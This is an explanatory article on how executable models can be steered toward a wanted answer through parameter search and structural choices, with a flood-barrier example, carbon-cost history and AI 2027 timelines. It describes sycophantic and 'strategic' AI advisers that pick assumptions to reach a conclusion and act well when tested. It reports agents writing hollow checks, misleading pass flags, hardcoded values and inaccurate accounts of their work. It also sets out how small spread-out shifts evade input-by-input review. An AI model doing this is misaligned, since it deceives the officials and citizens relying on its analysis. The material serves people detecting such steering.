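# Encoding a desired conclusion in the assumptions of an executable model

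## What an executable model's checks establish

An executable model is a quantitative argument that a computer can run, such as a spreadsheet that values a company or a short program that estimates whether a vaccine is worth its price. Governments, banks and charities base decisions on such models, and AI systems now write them on request. Anyone who receives the file can run it to confirm that the answer follows from the assumptions, but this doesn't show how the adviser who supplied the model chose those assumptions. An adviser who wanted a particular answer could have tried different assumptions until that answer came out, then deleted the earlier attempts, and the final file would still pass this check.

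The structure of a model is what it includes and how its quantities connect, which covers its equations, scope, stages and the shape of each curve. A parameter is a number that the structure takes as input, such as a discount rate or a yearly flood probability. A specification is one complete set of choices, covering structure, parameters and, where there are data, the method of analysis. Specification search means trying several specifications and choosing among them by the answers they give. The target answer is a conclusion that the adviser wants the model to reach regardless of the evidence. A steered model is one whose specification the adviser chose because it gives the target answer.

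Modellers routinely try several specifications. It is usually fine to choose between two equations by how well they predict new measurements, but a modeller who keeps whichever one makes the project look worthwhile has steered the model, even if both methods would select the same equation.

### Why people ask for a model they can run

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a chatbot answers an open question in prose, most of the choices behind the answer are hidden, so users can see neither its assumptions nor the alternatives to it. A spreadsheet seems to solve this problem. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, explained in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it was staying with spreadsheets because people who don't program can see which assumptions drive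 the result, which helps them vet the bad ones and catch simple mistakes.

AI companies make much the same case for their tools. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel is an add-in that builds and updates workbooks from plain-language requests. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), OpenAI argued that because the calculations run in Excel, teams can "trace assumptions, audit formulas, and verify how results were produced". Anthropic offers a rival add-in, Claude for Excel, which links its explanations to the cells they refer to. In the documentation, Anthropic gives a sample request to change the discount rate to 8% and update everything that depends on it, and advises against using the tool for audit-critical calculations without verification.

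*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* describes a system that takes a sheet of parameters (costs, the chances of moving between health states, and the value of each state) and writes a working cost-effectiveness model in Excel or R. Its developers compared the output with four models that people had programmed by hand. This comparison is a sensible test of whether the AI can turn a parameter sheet into a model, but it doesn't test whether the numbers on the sheet were right.

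Wanting a runnable model is reasonable because readers can challenge the assumptions in its cells, but specifications left out of the file are harder to challenge.

### A flood barrier

Suppose a coastal town asks an AI adviser whether to build a flood barrier. The town is invented, and so are the numbers. The adviser returns a small spreadsheet with six inputs:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the barrier, paid now | $100m |
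| Probability of a flood in any year | 2% |
| Damage from one flood | $300m |
| Share of the damage that the barrier prevents | 80% |
| Discount rate | 4% a year |
| Life of the barrier | 50 years |

The barrier's expected benefit in one year is 0.02 × $300m × 0.8, or $4.8m. This is an average, because the barrier saves $240m about once in fifty years and nothing in years without a flood.

The town pays today and collects the benefits over half a century, so the adviser has to put both on the same footing. Discounting does this by treating later money as worth less than present money. At a yearly rate r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1+r)^t today. At 4%, a dollar due in one year is worth about 96 cents and a dollar due in fifty years about 14 cents. Adding up these values for a dollar at the end of every year, for T years, gives

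(1 − (1+r)^−T) / r

With r = 0.04 and T = 50 the sum is 21.48. A steady dollar a year for fifty years is therefore worth $21.48 now, where simple addition would have given $50. The benefit-cost ratio, the present value of the benefits divided by the cost, is

0.02 × 300 × 0.8 × 21.48 / 100 = 1.03

A ratio above 1 means that the benefits exceed the cost, so the result supports building. The margin is about $3m on a $100m project, so a slightly different value for any of the inputs could reverse the conclusion.

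The adviser also made choices that don't appear in the table. The formula uses the same flood probability every year and the same damage for every flood, and it leaves out maintenance costs and the value of lives. A competent modeller might have made any of these structural choices differently, and varying the inputs doesn't test them. GiveWell says that in Monte Carlo simulation, where a computer runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, the spread of results reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about whether the modeller set the problem up the right way.

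### What each check catches

An internal check uses only the model itself. Examples include rerunning the code and checking the arithmetic, units and consistency. Looking up a cited source requires going outside the model, but it belongs with these checks because it has a similar limit.

The simplest check is to redo the arithmetic. In the barrier model, this would catch an adviser typing 80 where the formula needs 0.8, or counting 49 years of benefits. AI agents do make mistakes of this kind. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had about 20 agents build financial workbooks from scratch for 101 tasks. One agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, and another recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. But a reviewer who confirms that 0.02 × 300 × 0.8 × 21.48 / 100 is 1.03 learns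 nothing about whether the 2% is right.

Checking the units is a little stronger. Multiplying dollars per flood by floods per year gives dollars per year, which the discounting factor turns into dollars today. Dividing by dollars then leaves a pure number, as a ratio should be. The check catches damage entered in thousands when the cost is in millions, provided someone labelled the columns. It also catches a ten-year flood probability that the adviser used as a yearly one. It can't catch a yearly probability that is too high, because a yearly probability has the right unit whatever its size.

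Consistency checks compare one part of the model with another. The discount rate should be the same on every sheet, a balance sheet should balance, and a probability should lie between zero and one. Their weakness is that the adviser often writes the tests as well as the model. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that forecast each quantity as the average of the past five years, then added a test that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest past values. An average always lies in that range, so passing the test showed nothing about the forecast. In another workbook, an overall error flag counted only cells marked "FAIL" and ignored cells in which the test itself had broken, so it could display "OK" even when tests were broken. The researchers found a misleading flag of this sort in dozens of workbooks from several agents. These faults can occur without any motive to mislead, but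 they would help an agent that had one.

Rerunning the model shows whether the file produces the answer in the covering note, and some files don't. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the AI agents GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often replaced formulas with fixed numbers, so the workbook looked complete but nobody could update it. A reader of the barrier spreadsheet can test for this by changing the discount rate. If the ratio stays at 1.03, it was entered as a fixed number.

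A model that reruns properly may still be one of many that would. Squiggle AI is a tool that writes small probabilistic models, including cost-effectiveness estimates, and keeps repairing the code until it runs, so every model it produces passes the rerun check. *Introducing Squiggle AI*, the announcement by its makers, warns users not to trust the key assumptions and adds that different runs often reach very different results. The makers therefore advise generating several models per question and adjusting them heavily. This is good advice for an honest user, but an adviser with a target answer can also generate ten working models with little effort and hand over the one whose result it prefers.

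*ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how much a rerun reveals about how a model was developed. It describes a system in which an AI agent derives equations for physical systems, such as a mobile robot or a laboratory fermenter, from measured data, while surrounding software logs everything the agent does. The paper compares the agent's written accounts of 30 recommended models with the logs. In all 30, the parameter values matched what the agent's scripts computed. In nine, one claim about where the model's structure came from was wrong. Some accounts credited a choice to an analysis that the agent had run only afterwards, and others described a comparison as broader than it had been. There is no sign that the agent was aiming for a particular equation, and the errors were small, but only the logs revealed them.

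In one of the fermenter models, the agent listed a parameter as fitted to the data, but its value was exactly the upper limit the agent had imposed to keep the calculation stable. A rerun would reproduce that value, but a reader who saw it labeled "fitted" could still think the data alone had determined it. The agent disclosed this among the model's limitations.

The remaining check is of the sources. If the spreadsheet cites a flood study for the 2%, the reviewer opens the study and looks for the number. This is worth doing because some outputs in *FrontierFinance* contained unsupported or fabricated values that were hard to spot among otherwise valid results. But if five respectable studies give five different probabilities, an accurate citation of any one of them passes, and the reviewer doesn't learn about the other four. The number may also come from a real study of a different stretch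 of coast.

The British Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the manual for analysts in government, separates verification, which is checking that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it suits its intended use. Most of the checks above are verification. (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) used the words more strictly in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, arguing that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system at all, partly because model results are never unique.) The manual also calls for an assumptions log, which records who made each assumption, when and why, and who signed it off. Of the documents a reviewer normally gets, the log comes closest to showing how the adviser picked the numbers. But it is the adviser's own account, and Derner and colleagues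 found most of their discrepancies in accounts of that kind. The manual also requires someone independent of the analyst to assure the work, which helps more, at least if that person looks beyond the file.

AI tools have made it trivial to reproduce a published analysis, according to Jessica in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She expects that once such checks become standard, researchers and their AI tools will plan for them from the start. That will eliminate many errors, but an adviser with a target answer can plan for the checks too, so easier checking won't rule out assumptions chosen to produce that answer.

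### Three advisers, one file

If 2% is too high for this town and a fair reading of the evidence would have put the barrier below break-even, the adviser could have arrived at 2% in at least three ways.

The AI may have made an honest modelling error, such as using a regional figure without noticing that the town sits on higher ground. Errors of judgement like this are common. Poeltl and colleagues found that 85% of the stronger agents' wrong answers occurred because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement, and only 13% because it built or delivered the workbook badly. One agent compared a profit figure that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, a mistake that can occur even when all the arithmetic is correct. So a strange assumption in an AI-built model is weak evidence of a motive.

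A sycophantic adviser is an AI that shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want. The mayor mentioned that she had promised voters the barrier, so the adviser chose a probability that would please her. A strategic adviser shifts its answer to serve its own aim. It wants the barrier built, perhaps because of its training or because somebody tampered with it, and it would have picked 2% even for a mayor who hated the idea.

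The sycophantic adviser, the strategic adviser and the adviser who misread the map can all produce the same spreadsheet, with the same citation for the 2%. They differ in what they would have done in other circumstances. If the request is repeated in the voice of a mayor who opposes the barrier, the sycophantic adviser's number should fall. The other two advisers' numbers should stay the same, so this test can't distinguish between them. The strategic adviser also has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test.

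A long series of models gives better evidence than a single model of whether errors are careless or steered. Careless errors should sometimes favour a project and sometimes count against it, while steered errors consistently favour the desired conclusion. This is only a tendency, because honest modellers can also repeat the same kind of error. Squiggle AI's models, according to its makers, are often overconfident and leave out important considerations. An adviser that always omits maintenance costs will make every barrier look better than it is, even if it isn't trying to get any of them built.

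## Reaching a target answer by choosing parameter values

The normal way to use the barrier model is to enter six inputs and read off the ratio. An adviser with a target answer can do the opposite, fixing the ratio and solving for the inputs. This is inversion. With one unknown it takes a line of algebra. The flood probability that produces a benefit-cost ratio R is

p = R × cost / (damage × share prevented × discounting sum)

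With R = 1 and the other inputs unchanged, p = 100 / (300 × 0.8 × 21.48), or 1.94%. Honest analysts often calculate this break-even point, which would help the town by showing that the decision depends on whether the true probability is above or below 1.94%. The calculation becomes steering when the adviser enters 1.94% in the spreadsheet and presents it as an estimate.

Suppose the adviser wants to double the ratio to 2.06. A change to any single input large enough to do this would be easy to notice. The flood probability would have to be 4%, the damage $600m, or the discount rate about 0.6%. The share of damage prevented would have to be 160%, which is impossible. A longer lifespan wouldn't be enough either, because at a 4% discount rate even a barrier that lasted forever would only raise the ratio to 1.20.

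The problem is much easier when the adviser can vary several inputs. One equation in n unknowns usually has many solutions, since the adviser can pick plausible values for n − 1 of them and solve for the last. For example, a ratio of 1.50 follows from a 2.5% flood probability and $350m of damage, with everything else unchanged. It also follows from a 2.2% probability, $330m of damage, 85% of damage prevented, a 3.5% discount rate and a 55-year life. The adviser can then choose the solution whose values look most ordinary, preferably round numbers that have already been published.

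### Two more barriers

The table gives two more versions of the barrier. Both keep the $100m cost and the same equations as before, though changing the equations would give the adviser even more control over the result. The ratio next to each new value is the result of changing only that input.

| Parameter | Base | High case | Ratio, this change alone | Low case | Ratio, this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
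| Yearly flood probability | 2% | 2.5% | 1.29 | 1.6% | 0.82 |
| Damage from one flood | $300m | $350m | 1.20 | $250m | 0.86 |
| Share prevented | 80% | 85% | 1.10 | 75% | 0.97 |
| Discount rate | 4% | 3% | 1.24 | 5% | 0.88 |
| Life of the barrier | 50 years | 60 years | 1.09 | 40 years | 0.95 |
| **All five together** | **1.03** | | **2.06** | | **0.51** |

In the high case the barrier returns about $106m more than it costs, and in the low case it loses about $49m. The largest single change, to the flood probability, raises the ratio by only 25% or lowers it by 20%, but the model multiplies its inputs, so the changes compound. They also interact slightly. Extending the barrier's life by ten years adds 5% to the benefits at a 4% discount rate and 8% at 3%, because the lower rate gives distant years more weight.

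A reviewer who receives only the high case has no base column to compare it with. The usual next step is a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see how much the answer changes. If the reviewer varies them one at a time, the high case looks robust, because returning any one input to its base value still leaves a ratio of about 1.65 or more. The reviewer would have to change several inputs at once to see how much the result depends on all of them being set to raise the ratio.

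### Why more parameters make steering harder to see

The barrier example has few inputs, but many real models have dozens. A short derivation, original to this reference, shows how much the extra inputs help an adviser who has a target answer.

Suppose that an honest analyst would have a best estimate for each input and some uncertainty around it. The standard deviation measures the width of that uncertainty. If the uncertainty follows the usual bell curve, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the best estimate about two-thirds of the time. Write zᵢ for how far the adviser moves input i, counted in that input's own standard deviations, and bᵢ for how much the output changes when input i rises by one standard deviation. For small moves the output responds roughly in a straight line, so

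change in output ≈ b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of the output is

σ = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²)

The adviser wants to move the output by k of these standard deviations while keeping the inputs inconspicuous. A simple measure of conspicuousness is the sum of the squared shifts, which penalises one large move more than several small ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum can't be less than k², and the adviser reaches that minimum by setting

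zᵢ = k × bᵢ / σ

When every input has the same influence b, σ is b√n and each shift comes to k/√n.

With k = 2 and n = 16, each input moves by half a standard deviation. The shift would be two standard deviations with one input, one with four inputs, and a quarter with 64. Each input needs a smaller shift as n grows because honest errors partly cancel, while the adviser's shifts all push the output the same way. Sixteen independent inputs give the output a standard deviation only four times what one of them contributes. Sixteen shifts of half a standard deviation in the same direction move the output by eight times that contribution, which is two of the output's standard deviations.

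Under a normal distribution, an honest value would fall at least half a standard deviation from the centre about 62% of the time, so no reviewer could reasonably object to any one input shifted by that much. An output two standard deviations too high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A reviewer who checks the inputs one by one will miss how unlikely the combined result is, but a test that adds up the small shifts may detect it.

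In practice, inputs rarely have equal influence. Suppose one input accounts for half the variance of the output and fifteen others share the rest equally. For k = 2, the least conspicuous solution moves the dominant input by 1.41 standard deviations and each of the others by 0.37. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the most influential inputs. But an adviser who expects this can leave the dominant input alone and move each of the other fifteen by 0.73 standard deviations, which is still modest.

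The straight-line approximation gets worse as the shifts grow. For a model that multiplies its inputs, as the barrier's does, the approximation is more accurate when applied to the logarithm of the ratio. If each step from the base to the high case is one standard deviation, the five steps together raise the logarithm by about two. The result also assumes that the inputs are independent, but a river that floods often may well flood deeply too. When high values tend to occur together, a model built without steering will give results far from the centre more often, so a run of high inputs is weaker evidence of steering.

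The same thing could happen in a real model published by GiveWell, a simplified estimate of how much good a bed-net campaign in Uganda does per dollar, relative to giving the money away as cash. For each main input, GiveWell lists a best guess and a 25th and 75th percentile, and it expects the true value to fall between those percentiles half the time. Its best guess for the whole campaign is 18 times as good as cash, with a range from 7 to 27. Suppose four inputs move to the favourable end of GiveWell's own ranges: $18 per child reached instead of $22, nets that last 2.3 years instead of 2.0, a malaria death rate of 0.9% instead of 0.6%, and a 58% reduction in deaths instead of 51%. If the other inputs stay the same, the estimate rises to about 43 times as good as cash, far above GiveWell's upper figure of 27.

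GiveWell prefers to apply its scepticism to individual inputs because it thinks people have better intuitions about how much a deworming pill could raise adult income, for example, than about how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. This makes sense for an organisation checking its own honest work, but checking single inputs is a weaker way to detect steering, because each input can be off by half a standard deviation while the total is off by two.

 

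In *BCA criticisms 1*, on the blog Pannell Discussions, the economist David Pannell discusses the complaint that benefit-cost analysis, which he teaches, can produce any result you want. He accepts that people sometimes manipulate it, but points out that they can manipulate every other kind of decision analysis too. His remedies include openness about the source of each number, independent review, and what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, which means comparing the forecast with the costs and benefits of similar finished projects. The outside view is the most effective of these against small shifts in parameter values, because it tests the total. But it cannot be used for some of the most important models, because they have no similar finished projects to compare with.

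### The social cost of carbon

One such model estimates the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the climate damage done by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to weigh the benefits of a regulation against its costs. A rule that avoids a million tons of emissions is credited with $51 million in benefits if the figure is $51 per ton, and $7 million if it is $7. Both have been official values for a ton emitted in 2020.

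| Period | Official value | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | $42 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017–2020 | $7 or $1 (2018 dollars) | 3% or 7% | United States only |
| From 2021 | $51 (2020 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
| EPA, from 2023 | $190 (2020 dollars) | 2% at first, then falling | Worldwide |
| Since May 2025 | None | – | – |

*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, covers the early history. After a court ruling in 2008, agencies used their own estimates of the cost, which ranged from $0 to $159. The White House convened a working group in 2009 to agree on one set. The group ran three published models with the same assumptions about population, growth and emissions, counted damage worldwide, and discounted at 2.5%, 3% and 5%, with 3% as the central rate.

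The group's 2013 revision updated the science. It kept the same discount rates and worldwide scope but switched to newer versions of the three models, which had new treatments of sea-level rise, farming and abrupt climate shifts (White House, 2015).

In 2017, President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, the government's general 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ran the same three models with no new science, changing only two assumptions. Counting only damage within the United States cut the figure from $50 to $7 at a 3% discount rate, and raising the rate to 7% cut it to $1. The discount rate has a large effect because the damage lasts for centuries. A loss of $100 a hundred years from now is worth $5.20 today at 3% and about 12 cents at 7%.

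In 2021 the new administration reversed both choices, again without new science. The *Technical Support Document* (2021) from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases restored the 2016 values and adjusted them only for inflation. The resulting estimates were $51 at a 3% discount rate, $14 at 5% and $76 at 2.5%.

The rise to $190 is harder to divide among its causes. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) used new projections of population and emissions, a newer climate model and three new estimates of damage. It also lowered the starting discount rates to 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions is about to get much more expensive*, on the legal news site Mondaq, attributed the increase largely to the combination of the lower rate and better science. In the 2021 figures, going from 3% to 2.5% raised the value by half with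 the models unchanged, which gives some idea of the rate's share. But EPA based its choice of rate partly on evidence about real market interest rates. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the report a "huge advance".

### The reasons each side gave

Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents. Texas officials told GAO that counting worldwide damages made a power plant rule look worthwhile when it might not have benefited the United States at all. Montana's utility regulator objected to counting benefits to other countries that had made only weak commitments of their own. The working group replied that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and that harm abroad affects Americans through trade, migration and political instability. It also argued that US emission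 cuts encourage other countries to make cuts that benefit Americans.

The dispute over discounting is about what a regulation displaces. Circular A-4 gives 7% as the average pre-tax return on private capital, which is the appropriate rate if a regulation mainly displaces investment. Its 3% rate approximates the rate at which consumers trade present for future spending. The working group held that the consumer rate is right for effects across generations, and that using a return on capital understates climate damage.

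Each side could cite Circular A-4 for its position. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of climate regulation, accused the Obama administration of ignoring the circular's guidance on domestic scope and the 7% rate. But the circular also lets agencies report effects abroad separately and test lower rates when a rule affects future generations. Budget office staff told GAO that agencies have room under the circular to adapt both choices.

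The presidential orders gave instructions on scope before anyone recalculated the figure, and anyone familiar with the models could have predicted whether it would rise or fall. None of this proves that either administration chose its assumptions to reach a particular number. Both published them and defended them.

### No official value

The current policy is to have no figure. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a memo from the White House office that reviews regulations, Clark (2025) told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions and predicted that exceptions would be "few to none". He argued that the uncertainties, including future growth, population and the discount rate, are too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. He also questioned whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, contrary to the scientific consensus.

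Uncertainty about the size of a cost is a reason to report a range. Leaving the cost out gives the same total as setting it to zero, as the climate scientist Robert Kopp objected in Telegraph India's *Carbon ostrich of climate change economics*. The 2008 court had already ruled that although estimates varied, the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

EPA applied the policy within weeks. Its analysis of a proposal to repeal carbon limits on power plants assigned no dollar value to the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). The agency announced the final repeal on 14 September 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026, *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants*), and environmental groups plan to challenge it in court. In late October, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane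 from oil and gas production (Zycher, 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*).

### When every value has a citation

When the literature offers several values for a parameter, a modeller can cite a source accurately and still have picked the value to reach a target answer. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (2021), a meta-analysis by the economist Richard Tol, covers 5,905 estimates from 207 papers, which rest on different assumptions. An adviser who wants a low or a high figure can find a peer-reviewed source for it.

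Asking for a value near the middle of the literature is better, but it assumes the middle is neutral. The experts Moore and colleagues surveyed thought the published estimates were too low, partly because of the discount rates and damage functions behind them. The researchers then built a distribution closer to the experts' views, with an average of $284 a ton and 90% of values between $32 and $874. A reviewer could accept either end of that range as defensible, although the higher is 27 times the lower.

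The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the barrier. If published flood studies support anything from 1.6% to 2.5%, and the other inputs have similar ranges, then every value in both the high and low cases can have an accurate citation. To tell whether the adviser steered the result, the reviewer also needs to know which values the adviser passed over and why. For some inputs, no source could settle the value. GiveWell cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87% because it doubts the evidence, and says it can't tell whether this brings the estimate closer to the truth.

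## Reaching a target answer by choosing the model's structure

An adviser with a target answer can leave every input at a respectable value and change the equations instead. This is harder for a reviewer to question, because an assumption made by leaving something out has no cell in the spreadsheet. A reviewer who doubts the 2% flood probability can find it in the barrier spreadsheet and change it, but can't vary the growth in flood damage if the adviser never put growth in the model.

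### Structural choices on the barrier

Each row of the table has one structural change to the original barrier. The inputs keep their values unless the change replaces them.

| Structural choice | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.03 |
| Damage from a flood grows 1.5% a year | 1.37 |
| Lost wages and trade add 25% to the damage | 1.29 |
| Average of the results at 2% and 6% discount rates, in place of 4% | 1.13 |
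| Maintenance costs $1m a year | 0.85 |
| Four stages of protection at 90% each, in place of one figure of 80% | 0.85 |
| New building behind the barrier cancels 20% of the benefit | 0.82 |

Every model leaves things out. Omitting a cost such as maintenance makes the barrier look better, and omitting a benefit such as uninterrupted trade makes it look worse. EPA made this kind of choice in 2017 when it decided to count only domestic climate damage.

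The adviser also chooses what to compare the barrier with. The ratio of 1.03 compares it with doing nothing. Suppose that raising the houses would cost $30m and prevent half of the damage. The barrier then costs $70m more than raising the houses and adds only $39m of benefits, so it is a poor choice even though its ratio is above 1. In prose, a subtle change in the question can also change the conclusion. Ye and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is asked whether we should fear death and replies that fearing it isn't useful, which answers an easier question.

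Splitting an estimate into stages lowers it when the stages are multiplied together. An adviser who wants to stop the barrier could point out that the gates must close in time, the wall must hold, the pumps must run and the water must not come round the side. If each of these is given a 90% chance, the product is 66% and the ratio falls to 0.85, even though 90% seems more generous than the original 80%. When stages are added together, as in a building schedule, each extra stage increases the total.

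The functional form is the shape of the curve that carries a trend forward. If damage grows 1.5% a year because the town gets richer, the discounting sum becomes

(1.015/1.04) + (1.015/1.04)² + … + (1.015/1.04)⁵⁰ = 28.57

instead of 21.48, which gives the ratio of 1.37. Growth along a straight line, adding 1.5% of today's damage each year, gives 1.31. The two versions differ by less than 1% after ten years. After fifty, damage stands at 2.1 times today's level on the first curve and 1.75 times on the second. A curve that bends upwards favours any project whose benefits arrive late.

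A feedback is an effect of the project on the model's own inputs. People build on land that a barrier protects, so a flood that gets over the top destroys more than it would have before. If this cancels 20% of the benefit, the ratio is 0.82, and a model without the feedback overstates the barrier's benefit. Other feedbacks help the project. For example, a safer town might attract firms whose taxes would help pay for the barrier. An adviser can include the helpful feedbacks and say nothing about the rest.

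The result also depends on how the model combines uncertainties. If experts are evenly split between discount rates of 2% and 6%, the adviser can average the rates, which gives 4% and the original ratio of 1.03. Running the model at each rate and averaging the two results gives 1.13, because the low rate adds more to the benefits than the high rate takes away. The adviser can also choose what to report. The ratio of 1.03 is an average over all the floods that might happen. Someone who opposes the barrier could instead simulate thousands of fifty-year periods and report that it fails to repay its cost in about 59% of them. Both statements are correct. A single flood in the first 22 years would repay the cost, but the chance of one is only 36%.

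These choices compound, as the parameters do. Growing damage and lost trade together raise the ratio to 1.71, while the last three rows of the table together lower it to 0.56. A competent modeller could defend each choice, and a reviewer has to think of a missing equation to question it.

### How far a search can reach

The adviser can try every combination of choices without knowing in advance which will help. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 models, and a short program can run all of them for the barrier in less than a second.

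As a benchmark for how extreme the best of these might be, suppose that each model's answer were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The chance that all N draws fall below some value is the chance that one draw does, raised to the power N. With 1,000 draws, the median and mean of the largest draw are therefore both about 3.2. An adviser who ran only one model would get an answer that high about seven times in 10,000.

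Most of the gain comes from the early attempts. The largest of 10 draws averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 100 averages 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 averages only 3.9. A search of 10 models therefore gets nearly half as far above the mean as a search of 1,000.

Real models don't give independent answers. Two barrier models that differ only in whether they count maintenance share nine of their ten choices, as well as all their inputs, so their answers rise and fall together. Suppose that any two models have a correlation of ρ. Each answer then consists of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Choosing among the models can't exploit the shared part, because it is the same for every candidate. Only the individual part is left, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ), so the average gain from the search is

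√(1 − ρ) × 3.2

This comes to 2.3 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.4 with a correlation of 0.8. If the barrier models' ratios centred on 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of 1,000 would average about 1.7 under independence and 1.3 with a correlation of 0.8, which would still be high enough to get the barrier built.

Correlation makes the search less powerful, but the same regularity can reduce the number of runs it needs. If each choice shifts the answer in the same direction whatever the other choices are, the adviser can run the starting model once, then reverse each choice in turn and keep the better option, which takes eleven runs instead of 1,024.

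Psychologists have measured how such freedom affects data analysis. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment did nothing, with 20 observations in each group. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time, so a fixed analysis should find a false effect in 5% of these experiments. The simulated researchers could choose among analyses and report whichever one was significant.

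| What the researcher could choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten observations per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four freedoms had acted separately, they would have produced a false positive in about 36% of experiments. The combined rate is much higher because each new choice multiplies the number of possible analyses. However, Simmons and colleagues counted effects in either direction. An adviser with a target answer needs an effect in one particular direction, which would occur roughly half as often.

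The same paper includes a real experiment with an impossible result. After students listened to the Beatles' *When I'm Sixty-Four*, the analysis showed them to be nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song. The researchers got this result by collecting many measures and adjusting for the age of each student's father. They thought most researchers who do this are honest and resolve ambiguous decisions in their own favour.

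### The AI 2027 timelines model

A model's structure matters most when there are no finished cases to compare its forecast with. Two published disputes about when advanced AI will arrive show how much it matters. The forecasters in both published their assumptions and argued about them openly, so neither dispute is evidence of bad faith.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. An accompanying model estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the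 task takes a human.

The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and asked when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set the requirement at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the other, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings on the second curve is

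4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The curve therefore doubles infinitely many times in less than four years, and the horizon becomes infinite.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 16 doublings. Those doublings take 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 months on the faster one. Both curves have the same starting point, first doubling time and endpoint, so the choice of curve alone halves the time.

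*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the forecast's code. The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only a nanosecond of work would reach any target horizon by the same date. titotal thought the forecasters gave very little reason for choosing this curve over the many others that grow faster than an exponential, and no reason for the 10%.

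The critique covers several other structural choices. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research and applies this feedback to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" accelerates. Removing the feedback from the more complex version moved Lifland's median date four years later. That version also adds a series of gaps between good test results and real engineering work, which total about two years at the forecasters' central estimates.

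The complex version began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on it to estimate when they would pass 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, which they set by judgement at 2.0. They reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal pointed out, every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the AI would never have reached that score. The simulation didn't use the dates from the fitted curve, because the forecasters had entered their own.

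titotal drew six curves to show how much freedom a modeller has. Someone could defend each one with a plausible story about which of METR's measurements to trust, but titotal endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
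| Exponential at the rapid pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

### The forecasters' answer and revisions

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They liked the section with the six curves and agreed that their choice of curve had been underdeveloped. But they stood by faster-than-exponential growth, and Lifland wrote that it deserved more than the 45% he had given it.

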